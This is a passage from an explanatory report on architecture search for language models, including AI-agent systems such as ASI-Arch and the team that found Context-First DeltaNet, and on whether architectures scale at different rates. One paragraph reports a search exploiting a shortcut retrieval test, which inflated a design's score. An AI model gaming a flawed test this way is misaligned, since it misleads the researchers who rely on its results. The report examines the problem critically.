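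Zhao and colleagues also repeated the exercise with 19 newer or previously untested changes, in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. With so many comparisons, some changes will look good by chance. After correcting for this, only two showed a significant improvement. One of the two then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

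Their test included Primer's squared ReLU. It raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points over a baseline that already used SwiGLU, which was not significant after the correction. At 3 billion parameters it was 0.9 points ahead, but with only one run of each model. Squared ReLU may therefore be slightly better than the standard choice, but there is no sign here of a gain large enough to matter much for the pace of progress. However, some changes whose inventors report gains in much larger models did badly in this test, so retests at 1 to 3 billion parameters could miss changes that help only in larger models.

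### Searches for cheaper models

Many newer searches start from an already trained model. The candidates inherit most of what that model learned, which avoids the most compute-intensive part of architecture search. The best-documented example is NVIDIA's Puzzle, which Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) applied to Llama 3.1 70B, a transformer with 80 layers.

For each layer, Puzzle considers six versions of the attention part and nine of the MLP. It can keep all of the attention part's stored keys and values, keep fewer of them, replace the part with a single matrix multiplication, or remove it. It can keep the MLP at full width, shrink it to as little as 10% of that width, or replace or remove it in the same way. That makes 54 combinations per layer and 54^80, or about 10^138, for the whole 80-layer model.

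Puzzle never trains most of these models. In the first stage, it trains each replacement part separately to imitate the original part, by minimising

error = MSE(original output, new output) / MSE(original output, 0)

where MSE is the mean squared difference. An error of 0 means perfect imitation, and an error of 1 is no better than always outputting zero. Because Puzzle trains the attention and MLP versions separately, it has at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 parts to train, instead of 54 × 80 = 4,320 complete layers.

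In the second stage, Puzzle scores each part and uses an optimisation program to choose the best combination within set limits on memory and speed. The parts have never been used together, so small errors can build up from layer to layer. A final stage therefore trains the whole assembled model to imitate the original.

The resulting models, with 49 and 51 billion parameters, process 2.17 times as much text per second as the original and keep 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. Each fits on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Puzzle needed at most 45 billion tokens of training, about 0.3% of the 15 trillion that Meta used for the original.

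This is a large and useful saving, but the search space contains only the original parts and more efficient substitutes for them. The search can therefore identify which parts of a model are dispensable, but it is unlikely to find a more capable design. Bercovich and colleagues do report that their models surpassed the original in some abilities, but only after additional alignment training.

NVIDIA has continued this work. Its Jet-Nemotron models also come from a search that begins after training and concentrates on the attention layers. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a search that cut a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion, and from 12 billion active per token to 9 billion, so that a compressed version fits in 24 gigabytes of memory. A small component called a router learns which parts to keep, by minimising

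imitation error + λ × (penalty for missing the size target)

The number λ sets how much the size target matters. The size penalty influences which parts of the model are kept, but the remaining weights learn only from the imitation error, so the penalty does not directly distort what they learn.

Other searches design small models for particular uses. *STAR* (2024), from the American company Liquid AI, uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for high-quality designs with few parameters, in a space that includes attention and its alternatives. *LLMForge* (2026) searches for models suited to phones and other small devices. The paper retrains four published models from scratch with the same data and recipe as its own candidates, providing the kind of strong baseline that many earlier papers lacked. Searches are also starting to need very little compute. *DASH* (2026) presents a way to choose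 the attention layers of a hybrid model in minutes on one GPU.

Some of these searches have reportedly improved quality. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that a small hybrid model, found by searching for parameter efficiency, beat every baseline of about 500 million parameters by at least 1.21 percentage points on commonsense reasoning and 0.74 in perplexity. The models were compared at equal size, but not necessarily at equal training compute, and they are tiny by current standards.

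The clearest benefit of search for language models has been more efficient inference. A developer can use this to serve more people or run more copies of a model on the same chips, but each copy is no more capable than before. Primer has the best-supported gain in training efficiency, about 1.2 to 2 times over a strengthened transformer. The later test of squared ReLU suggests that little of that gain remains over today's standard design.

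The companies that build the strongest language models publish few details of their designs, so it is not publicly known whether any of today's leading models has an architecture found by search. Search has shaped some models that people use, including Meena in 2020 and NVIDIA's compressed models now. In each case, the search started from an architecture that people had designed.

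## What have AI agents found when they design architectures?

Conventional searches choose from operations and connections that people listed in advance. An AI agent built on a large language model (LLM) can write the code for a new layer, so it is limited only by its instructions and its ability. Since 2025, such agents have produced language-model layers that do slightly better than recent human designs. In the most closely matched comparison, the gain was equivalent to using roughly 10% more training compute. None of these tests used models with more than about 3 billion parameters.

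### How ASI-Arch works

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built ASI-Arch, a system that designs linear-attention layers. It starts from DeltaNet, a human design. Ordinary linear attention adds each new key and value to its memory table. DeltaNet first checks what the table already returns for the key, then corrects the error:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1)k_t) k_tᵀ

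S is the table, and β_t sets how much of the error the model corrects. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, can also erase old content from the table.

ASI-Arch runs three LLM-based modules in a loop. The Researcher module receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, notes from past experiments, and entries from a knowledge base that the team compiled from about 100 papers on linear attention. It then writes the code for a new layer and a justification for the design. Before any training, separate LLM checks reject near-copies of earlier designs and code that lets the model see later tokens.

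The Engineer trains the design. If the code crashes, a debugging agent repairs it. A monitor stops any run that takes more than twice as long as the baseline. The Analyzer then compares the result with similar designs, works out which changes helped and stores the lessons for the next round.

The system ranks designs by

fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + LLM judge]

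The function σ is an S-shaped curve that levels off, so no single measurement can dominate. The judge is an LLM that scores each design from 0 to 1 for simplicity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. After about 900 experiments, the first two terms had begun to level off, and the judge's score gained influence. The judge's scale is questionable because Xu and colleagues told it to treat Gated DeltaNet as a perfect ten and DeltaNet as a five, but Gated DeltaNet had lower average accuracy than DeltaNet in their largest tests.

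The team tested most designs only in very small models.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | – |

About three-quarters of the designs passed the first stage, so beating DeltaNet at 20 million parameters was not very hard. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

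Xu and colleagues describe this as removing the fixed search space. The agents had much more freedom than in a conventional search, but their instructions still ruled out ordinary attention and fixed the model's width and number of attention heads. The system also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below the baseline, on the assumption that the model was seeing the answers. This is a sensible precaution against bugs, but it would also have discarded any real improvement that large.

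### Is the best design three times better than Mamba2?

The main claim for ASI-Arch is that its best design improves on DeltaNet nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does, measured by average accuracy over 14 benchmarks at 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba2 is a state-space model that people designed.

| Model | Designed by | Average accuracy | Gain over DeltaNet | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
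| DeltaNet | People | 51.04% | – | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | People | 50.46% | −0.58 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | People | 51.38% | 0.34 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Arch | 52.01% | 0.97 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | ASI-Arch | 51.79% | 0.75 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-Arch | 51.61% | 0.57 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-Arch | 51.48% | 0.44 | 16.18 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-Arch | 51.11% | 0.07 | 16.26 |

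The 0.97 figure is the best of five results, while Mamba2 has only one. The five finalists gained 0.56 points on average, about 1.6 times as much as Mamba2.

Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain. Suppose that five designs are equally good and that random noise with standard deviation s affects each score. The best score will lie above the true value by an average of

s · ∫ x · 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16 s

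where φ is the normal bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. The gains of the five finalists have a standard deviation of 0.34 points. If all of that were noise, we would expect the best to gain about 0.56 + 1.16 × 0.34 = 0.95 points. The actual figure was 0.97.

The five designs could still differ in quality, because real differences of the same size would produce the same pattern. Someone would have to train each design several times to tell whether the differences are real, and the published table gives only one score for each.

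Some of the benchmarks are noisy. QA4MRE, a reading test, has only 120 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 0.83 points. Gated DeltaNet did badly on that test and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without those two, its average would be 0.29 points above DeltaNet's instead of 0.58 below, and FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet would grow to 1.15 points.

Perplexity is better evidence that the agents found an improvement, since it averages over many more predictions. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, all five finalists beat all three human designs, although HierGateNet beat Mamba2 by only 0.01.

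But the comparison gives each model the same number of tokens, not the same computing time. In training, the finalists processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. In the time a finalist took to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have trained on 18 to 22 billion. Better code might speed up the new designs, but at present part of their advantage comes from extra computation.

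The advantage was also smaller in larger models, so the smallest tests were a poor guide to its size. At 20 million parameters, the best of the 105 designs had a training loss 0.26 lower than Gated DeltaNet's. At 340 million parameters, the same design's loss was only 0.03 lower, and the largest lead of any design was 0.08.

The main table contains no transformer, so it cannot show whether ASI-Arch improved on the dominant architecture. The training was also short, at 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

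Xu and colleagues checked the search process by running it twice more, with a different LLM and 120 results per run. The best fitness scores were within 3.5% of each other. This suggests the search behaves consistently, but does not test whether the original finalists would win again at 1.3 billion parameters. They also compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system, using the same LLM and 120 attempts each. The lowest training loss ASI-Arch reached was 6.4% below DeltaNet's, compared with 0.9% below for OpenEvolve. The specialised system clearly helped, but this was not a comparison with random search.

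### Context-First DeltaNet

A search from October 2026 used a much stronger LLM and a fairer comparison. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up a team of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received a roughly 2,000-word description of a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. Each kept private notes, and all could read the shared results.

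The team had 80 rounds. In each round, one agent proposed a change to Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design from 2026. Two other agents reviewed the proposal, and a third wrote the code if the proposal passed. After the first 16 rounds, in which every agent had one turn, the system gave the next turn to the agent i with the highest value of

r̄_i + c · √(log N / N_i)

Here r̄_i is the agent's average reward, N_i is the number of turns it has had, N is the total number of turns, and recent turns count for more. An agent earned a reward only if its design beat the best one so far. The second term favours agents that have had few turns, so that the system does not stop choosing them too soon.

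Each design's score combined its improvements over GDN2 in loss, common-sense questions and retrieval of facts from a text. Every design received the same training compute, about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, so designs that needed more compute per token trained on fewer tokens. The system also rejected designs whose training steps took more than 1.2 times as long as GDN2's.

The 80 rounds produced 63 trained models with about 150 million parameters each. The best was Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), which adds a list of numbers, b, to GDN2's memory table. The model predicts the value for a key as

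prediction = b + S·k

The new term b is the same for every key, like the intercept of a line. When the prediction is wrong, the model corrects b first, then uses the table to correct the remaining error. This adds almost no computation.

Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and three human designs at 1.3 billion parameters, again with equal compute. KDA is a linear-attention design from the developers of Kimi.

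| Model | Tokens (billions) | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Common-sense accuracy | Synthetic retrieval | Real-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 16.27 | 12.04 | 53.73% | 54.99% | 33.17% |
| KDA | 99.2 | 16.05 | 11.66 | 53.90% | 59.11% | 32.47% |
| GDN2 | 87.2 | 16.05 | 11.22 | 52.65% | 66.86% | 32.52% |
| CFDN | 87.2 | 15.74 | 11.04 | 54.53% | 67.29% | 33.41% |

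CFDN did best in every column. Between the small and large tests, GDN2's training compute grew about 46-fold and its WikiText perplexity fell from 34.93 to 16.05. If loss fell by the same amount with each doubling of compute, GDN2 would need about 10% more compute to go from 16.05 to CFDN's 15.74, so CFDN's compute-equivalent gain on WikiText is roughly 1.1. The true figure is probably a little higher, because loss falls more slowly at larger scales. The same calculation gives about 1.04 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

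Even a gain this small could justify the search. The 63 models used about 10^21 FLOPs in total, not counting the compute used by the agents themselves. A lasting 10% gain would save that much compute in a single training run of about 10^22 FLOPs, and leading developers train with thousands of times more compute than such a run uses.

The accuracy results are less convincing. At 150 million parameters, CFDN scored slightly lower than GDN2 on common-sense questions (43.29% against 43.60%). At the larger size, CFDN led by 1.88 points, but BoolQ alone accounts for 0.81 of those points. All these models used the same random seed, so we do not know how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

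The retrieval results show how a search can exploit a flawed test. To save time, the system gave each model the first token of the answer and checked whether it predicted the rest correctly. On this shortcut test, CFDN scored 50.00% and GDN2 28.91% at 150 million parameters. On the full test, which required the models to write the whole answer themselves and included some longer texts, they scored 29.76% and 25.79%, so CFDN's lead fell from 21 points to 4. On the easiest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98.44% on the shortcut test and 1.00% on the full test. The larger CFDN solved that task, scoring 99.60%.

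The choice of objective also changed what the agents found. In another run, Liu and colleagues rewarded only lower loss on WikiText and LAMBADA. The winning architecture had a better LAMBADA perplexity than CFDN, 46.40 against 52.33, but did worse on common-sense questions, retrieval, and even WikiText, which was part of its objective.

They also removed parts of the team's organisation one at a time. CFDN scored 1.04 overall, on a scale where GDN2 scores 0. The best score was 0.54 without the descriptions of different fields, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 with turns in a fixed order. All three changes seem to lower the score, but each comparison rests on a single search, and one lucky design can decide the result. None of the runs replaced the agents with random changes to GDN2, so we cannot tell how much the agents' reasoning contributed.

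### Comparisons with a transformer

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did include a transformer. Its first system, AIRA-Compose, arranges ready-made layers. These are attention, MLP and Mamba layers, according to *AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design* (2026), a summary of the work, so the agents again choose from a fixed search space. Eleven agents had 24 hours to test arrangements in models with millions of parameters. The team then scaled the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

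The agents designed 14 architectures, some based only on the transformer and others combining it with Mamba. At 1 billion parameters, they consistently beat the design of Llama 3.2, Meta's transformer from 2024. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* reports an accuracy improvement of 2.4% for one of the transformers and 3.8% for one of the hybrids. The agents' designs also beat those found by Composer, another search method.

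These models trained on equal numbers of tokens, but not necessarily with equal compute. Still, the results suggest that the usual strict alternation of attention and MLP layers is not best, at least at this size. Scripps AI Enablement also lists one transformer that "scales" 54% faster than Llama 3.2. If that held for much larger models, it would matter more than a fixed gain of a few per cent. But a trend measured on models of up to 3 billion parameters is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

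In the second system, AIRA-Design, agents have more freedom because they write new mechanisms themselves. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs, their best designs did not beat the best human results but came within 2.3% on matching documents and 2.6% on classifying text. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 beat the published reference on another benchmark, Autoresearch, but agents there can change the whole training recipe as well as the architecture.

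### What does the language model contribute?

Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to run the control experiments that are missing for language models. These experiments suggest that LLMs are good at proposing a promising starting point or search space, but that ordinary search algorithms are often better at searching from there.

In AgentNAS, an LLM designs a complete network, splits it into slots, and writes several alternatives for each slot. A conventional algorithm then searches for the best combination. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* reports that the system beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, including some for which experts had designed specialized networks.

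The search space made a large difference. On CIFARTile, where the network must classify a grid of four small pictures, random search in the LLM's space had an error of 11.28% after 160 trials, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 trials in einspace, a space that people defined with a formal grammar. The LLM's space was also better on the other two tasks compared. In early architecture search, by contrast, people supplied the good search space and the algorithm added little.

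Better training settings explain less than half of the improvement. When the LLM could change only the settings for its first CIFARTile network, the error fell from 69.64% to 57.23%. When it could also change the architecture, the error fell to 11.20%.

The LLM's proposals soon stopped improving, and conventional search could sometimes find further improvements. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* repeated the full process with ten random seeds on six tasks. Searching the slots improved results by a statistically significant amount on three tasks. On the other three, the average test result was slightly worse than before the search.

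LLMasTool, a Sony system described in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026), gives the LLM even less control. It represents a network as a tree of modules. An algorithm chooses what kind of change to make and often where to make it, and the LLM fills in the details. The team compared several versions on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, training each of 100 designs for one pass through the data. The starting network had an accuracy of 24.21%. Letting the LLM rewrite the code freely raised this to 28.62%, and letting it choose changes to the tree raised it to 33.44%. The full system, with the algorithm choosing the kind of change, reached 40.78%.

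The LLM in this experiment was Qwen3-8B, which is tiny by current standards. A stronger model might need less supervision, so the result is weak evidence about agents such as those that designed CFDN. Yoshimura and colleagues also report a large lead over random search on CIFAR-100, 77.83% to 71.04% after 500 designs. But random search was limited to a much smaller space, where the best network scores 73.51%.

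*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with a control closer to random search. The method keeps a family tree of designs, and an LLM proposes changes to the most promising branches. For the control, the researchers asked the same LLM for 100 new designs, each written independently. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the best designs averaged 97.25% accuracy with the tree and 96.71% without it, and the worst run with the tree beat the best run without it. Learning from earlier results therefore improved accuracy by about half a percentage point.

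In longer runs, EvoTreeNAD reached 97.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than the 98.15% that Yang and colleagues got from a random architecture in 2019. It did beat the published figures for random search and DARTS, but those come from older papers that used different training. Results on CIFAR-10 still provide little evidence that an agent can find an architecture far better than a random one from a good search space.

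### How new are the designs?

The agents mostly recombine published ideas. Xu and colleagues asked an LLM to trace the origin of each component in ASI-Arch's designs. It attributed 51.7% of the components to the human literature, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. In the 105 successful designs, it classed only 6.6% of components as original. An LLM's judgement of originality is not very reliable, but the best designs do combine familiar parts, namely short convolutions, DeltaNet's memory and gates that control how much of each to use.

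ASI-Arch also applied its lessons to other human designs at 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, an older linear-attention model, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2, two stronger models. The improved GLA still scored slightly below the original Mamba2. The better human designs apparently already contained much of what the agents had learned.

CFDN has a similar history. An agent specialising in linear attention added the extra memory term, following a method that people had published earlier in 2026. Two other agents changed how the model updates that term. A fourth noticed that a version with lower loss was worse at retrieval, and reversed the order in which the two memories learn. This last step was useful research based on experimental results, though the design's main idea came from the literature.

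LLMasTool shows that such a system can depend on code people have already written. It draws on 1,422 modules that a program extracted from four public libraries. When Yoshimura and colleagues replaced most of these modules with basic operations, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 40.78% to 33.21%.

Recombining known parts can still be valuable, as many human designs do the same. But for rapid progress, the size of the gain matters more than its originality, and the gains so far are small. CFDN was also tested against GDN2 only up to about 7 × 10^20 FLOPs, roughly 1/140,000 of the compute used in today's large training runs. Its advantage in WikiText perplexity shrank from 3.1% at the smaller model size to 1.9% at the larger. Two sizes and one seed are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't suggest that the gain grows with scale.

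## Do different architectures improve with scale at the same rate?

An architecture search would matter most if it found a design with a higher scaling exponent, because the gain would then grow with compute.

The modern language model designs that researchers have measured seem to improve with scale at similar rates. Transformers, recent linear-attention models and hybrids differ mainly by a constant factor. Some older designs fall behind as they grow. The measurements are too rough to rule out a small difference in the exponent, which could become large over many orders of magnitude of scale.

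### The measured exponents

Many studies fit a version of the scaling law that separates model size from data:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor on the loss, as before. Training compute C is roughly 6ND. For a fixed C, the best mix of size and data keeps the two terms in proportion, so N^α grows in step with D^β. The reducible loss then falls as C^(−η), where

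η = αβ / (α + β)

Four studies compared several architectures under matched conditions. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) varied the amount of training data for three kinds of translation model. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM with a fixed-size memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested the linear-attention design KDA, alone and in a hybrid.

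| Architecture | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translation models | – | about 0.25, shared | – | up to 512 million sentence pairs | Bansal and colleagues |
| Transformer | – | – | 0.047–0.050, no floor | 80 million–7 billion parameters | Beck and colleagues |
| xLSTM | – | – | 0.046–0.047, no floor | 80 million–7 billion parameters | Beck and colleagues |
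| Transformer | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.115 | 60 million–1 billion parameters | Merrill and colleagues |
| Hybrid | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.111 | 60 million–1 billion parameters | Merrill and colleagues |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.101 | 60 million–1 billion parameters | Merrill and colleagues |
| Transformer | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.084 | 47 million–1.7 billion parameters | Siems and colleagues |
| KDA | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.084 | 47 million–1.7 billion parameters | Siems and colleagues |
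| KDA hybrid | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.085 | 47 million–1.7 billion parameters | Siems and colleagues |

(The compute exponents in the last six rows come from putting the published fits into the formula for η.)

Only exponents from the same study can be compared, because the studies used different data and split text into tokens differently. Beck and colleagues also fitted total loss without a floor, which makes the exponent look smaller. For example, the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers has a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093. Fitted without the floor between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOPs, the same curve would have an exponent of about 0.053.

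### Translation models

Bansal and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters to translate English into German. One was a standard transformer with an encoder and a decoder, one had an LSTM as its decoder, and one was a transformer with only a decoder. A single exponent p, of about 1/4, fitted all three:

L(D) = a·(1/D + c)^p

The numbers a and c differ between models, and c reflects a model's limited capacity. Once there is so much data that 1/D is much smaller than c, adding more hardly helps.

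If two architectures have the same exponent p and data is the limiting factor, the worse one can match the better one by using a fixed multiple of the better one's data, (a₁/a₂)^(1/p). For example, if p is 0.25 and the worse architecture's coefficient a is 5% higher, it needs 1.05^4, or about 1.22, times as much data at any target loss. If the exponents differed, that multiple would change as the loss fell.

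The task affects the exponent much more than the architecture does. Bansal and colleagues point out that Joel Hestness and colleagues found translation exponents in the same range of 0.25 to 0.3 with LSTMs in 2017. For ordinary language modelling, which has no source sentence, the exponent was only about 0.1. The kind of data can also matter. Filtering the sentence pairs or adding random noise barely changed the exponent, but machine-translating one side of each training pair made it much worse.

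A good fit with a shared exponent does not prove that the exponents are equal, because the separate values of a and c can compensate for a small difference. Bansal and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold for very different architectures.

### State-space models, linear attention and xLSTM

The original comparisons of Mamba and Mamba-2 with a modern transformer covered models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, about a tenfold range. Merrill and colleagues later tested Mamba-2 over a similar range, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that it fell behind the transformer in loss per byte on mathematics, code and question answering. At 1 billion parameters, pure Mamba-2's loss was 0.72, against 0.68 for the transformer. A hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention beat the transformer at most sizes but did slightly worse at the largest. Pure Gated DeltaNet, which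 has a fixed-size memory like Mamba-2's, beat the transformer at every size, so a fixed-size memory does not in itself make a model scale badly.

*Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) reports that three other designs of this kind, TNL, HGRN2 and cosFormer2, scale about as well as transformers. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports similar power laws for ordinary and linear attention in image models, though it tests only three model sizes.

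The xLSTM study by Beck and colleagues covers the widest range of compute, with 672 models trained using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs each. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, but its scaling exponents were also slightly lower, meaning its loss fell more slowly as compute increased. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. If that difference is real, xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain would halve over five orders of magnitude of compute. With 220 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 and 0.048, and the gain would fall by only about a fifth. Beck and colleagues report these exponents without error ranges, so the difference may be noise.

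The results also suggest that xLSTM's gain comes from needing less compute per token, which lets the same compute budget train a larger model. At the best model size for each budget, transformers and xLSTMs with the same number of parameters reached about the same loss. Attention takes up a growing share of a transformer's compute as texts get longer, so xLSTM's advantage grows too. Two developers with equal compute could therefore see different gains from xLSTM if one trains on longer texts.

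### Hybrid models

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, trained each of their three architectures at seven sizes and with five amounts of data per size. The 95% intervals on the resulting exponents are wide. For the parameter exponent, the interval is 0.14 to 0.34 for the transformer and 0.15 to 0.27 for the hybrid. The exponents are statistically indistinguishable, as the paper says, but intervals this wide would also hide a large difference.

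They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the rest. The clearest remaining difference was in the data coefficient B, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. This supports a constant gain only if the exponents are equal.

Merrill and colleagues also report that the hybrid's savings in training tokens grow with model size, from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. But this comparison fixes the target loss at 2.474 and varies only the model size, so the larger models reach the target with very little data. When each architecture instead has its best size for a given compute budget, the fitted curves imply a compute-equivalent gain that stays between about 1.6 and 1.8 from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The 95% intervals for the token savings are also wide, from 0.67 to 4.02 at 1 billion parameters and from 0.71 to 5.81 at 70 billion.

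A full-size training run is a better test. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on 5.5 trillion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, and compared it with Olmo 3, a similar transformer. The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, about a 1.5-fold gain. If the hybrid's exponent had been 10% higher than the transformer's, a 1.7-fold gain at 10^20 FLOPs would have grown to about 3.7-fold at this scale. The comparison is rough because both large models were trained on far more data than is best for their size, and a few training settings differed. It is still good evidence against a large difference in exponents.

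The KDA study shows how easily a fit can mislead. Siems and colleagues used a formula with an additional exponent, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^k

For large models, the rate of improvement with size depends on the product αk. With every parameter free, αk was 0.23 for KDA and 0.20 for the transformer. The difference in α alone was larger, at 0.53 for KDA and 0.40 for the transformer with 95% intervals that did not overlap, but KDA's lower k partly offset it.

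The difference shrinks further in terms of compute. When Siems and colleagues set the floor E to the same value for every model, their six architectures had implied compute exponents between 0.084 and 0.085. With a separate floor for each, the exponents ranged from 0.092 to 0.106. So the choice of floor changed the exponents more than the choice of architecture did. (The close agreement with a shared floor is partly luck, since the intervals on the individual parameters are much wider than that.)

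The two studies also find differences in opposite directions. In Merrill and colleagues' fits, Gated DeltaNet gains less than a transformer from extra parameters and more from extra data. In Siems and colleagues' fits with a shared floor, KDA, a close relative of Gated DeltaNet, gains more than a transformer from extra parameters and less from extra data. If the difference were a real property of these designs, it would probably have the same direction in both studies.

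Other comparisons from 2026 found similar results. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer with six hybrids in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They fitted curves to models with 15 to 65 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers, and checked the curves on models of up to 477 million. The loss curves of all seven designs nearly coincided. Prediction on long texts differed a lot early in training, but the gaps shrank over time. They found that the full-attention layers, which all seven designs share, carry most of the long-range information, and that the other layers mainly affect how quickly the full-attention layers learn to retrieve it.

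*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) tests a change to how layers pass their outputs to later layers. It reports an average compute-equivalent gain of 1.58 over an ordinary transformer across four model sizes. The new design had the lowest loss at all four sizes, but the average does not show whether the gain grows with model size.

### Ten architectures in one codebase

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known evidence that architectures improve with scale at different rates. The team trained ten architectures at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, using the same data, number of training steps and recipe. The best architecture changed with scale, and several that did well at small sizes fell behind at large ones.

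Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each architecture's loss against the logarithm of compute. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, but this slope is not a scaling exponent. Loss curves flatten as they approach their floor, so an architecture that starts with a lower loss can get a lower slope simply because it has less room to improve.

Their published losses allow a more direct comparison. The table below shows each model's compute divided by the compute a transformer would need to reach the same loss, estimated by interpolating between the transformers they trained. A figure of 2 means the model used twice as much compute as a transformer would need.

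| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL | Published slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with gated MLPs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| Lightweight convolutions | – | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 0.32 |
| Performer | – | 2.7 | 4.9 | 13 | – | 0.25 |

The transformers run from 16 million parameters (Tiny) to 2.9 billion (XL). Performer, an early form of linear attention, scaled worse than they did. It used 2.7 times as much compute as an equally good transformer at the small size and 13 times as much at the large one. Lightweight convolutions, which mix only nearby tokens, also fell steadily further behind. A test on small models would have badly underestimated these differences.

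The gated MLP variant, a relative of SwiGLU, kept a gain of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 up to the large size and then lost it at the largest. Each size had only one run, so the loss may be due to chance. The Evolved Transformer matched the transformer at the smallest size and was clearly less efficient at the two largest.

MLP-Mixer replaces attention with an MLP that mixes information across positions in the text. Its published slope of 0.32 is hard to reconcile with the main results, where a line through its four models has a slope of 0.46, compared with 0.41 for transformers of the same four sizes. It used more compute than a transformer to reach the same loss, but the gap showed no steady trend. Tay and colleagues used the mixing layers only in the encoder, so it was not a pure MLP model. Its improvement in loss also did not carry over to other tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding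 tests, the Mixer rose only from 55.1 to 58.9 between the small and XL sizes, while the transformer rose from 65.3 to 81.5.

The shared recipe is the main weakness of this study. Settings that suit a transformer may suit a convolutional model less and less as it grows, which would look like a lower exponent. Better tuning might have closed part of the gap, though probably not all of Performer's 13-fold disadvantage. Newer linear-attention designs do much better, so Performer's problem does not seem to apply to the whole family. The study shows that some architectures scale worse than the transformer, but it contains no clear case of one that scales better.

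### Theories of what sets the exponent

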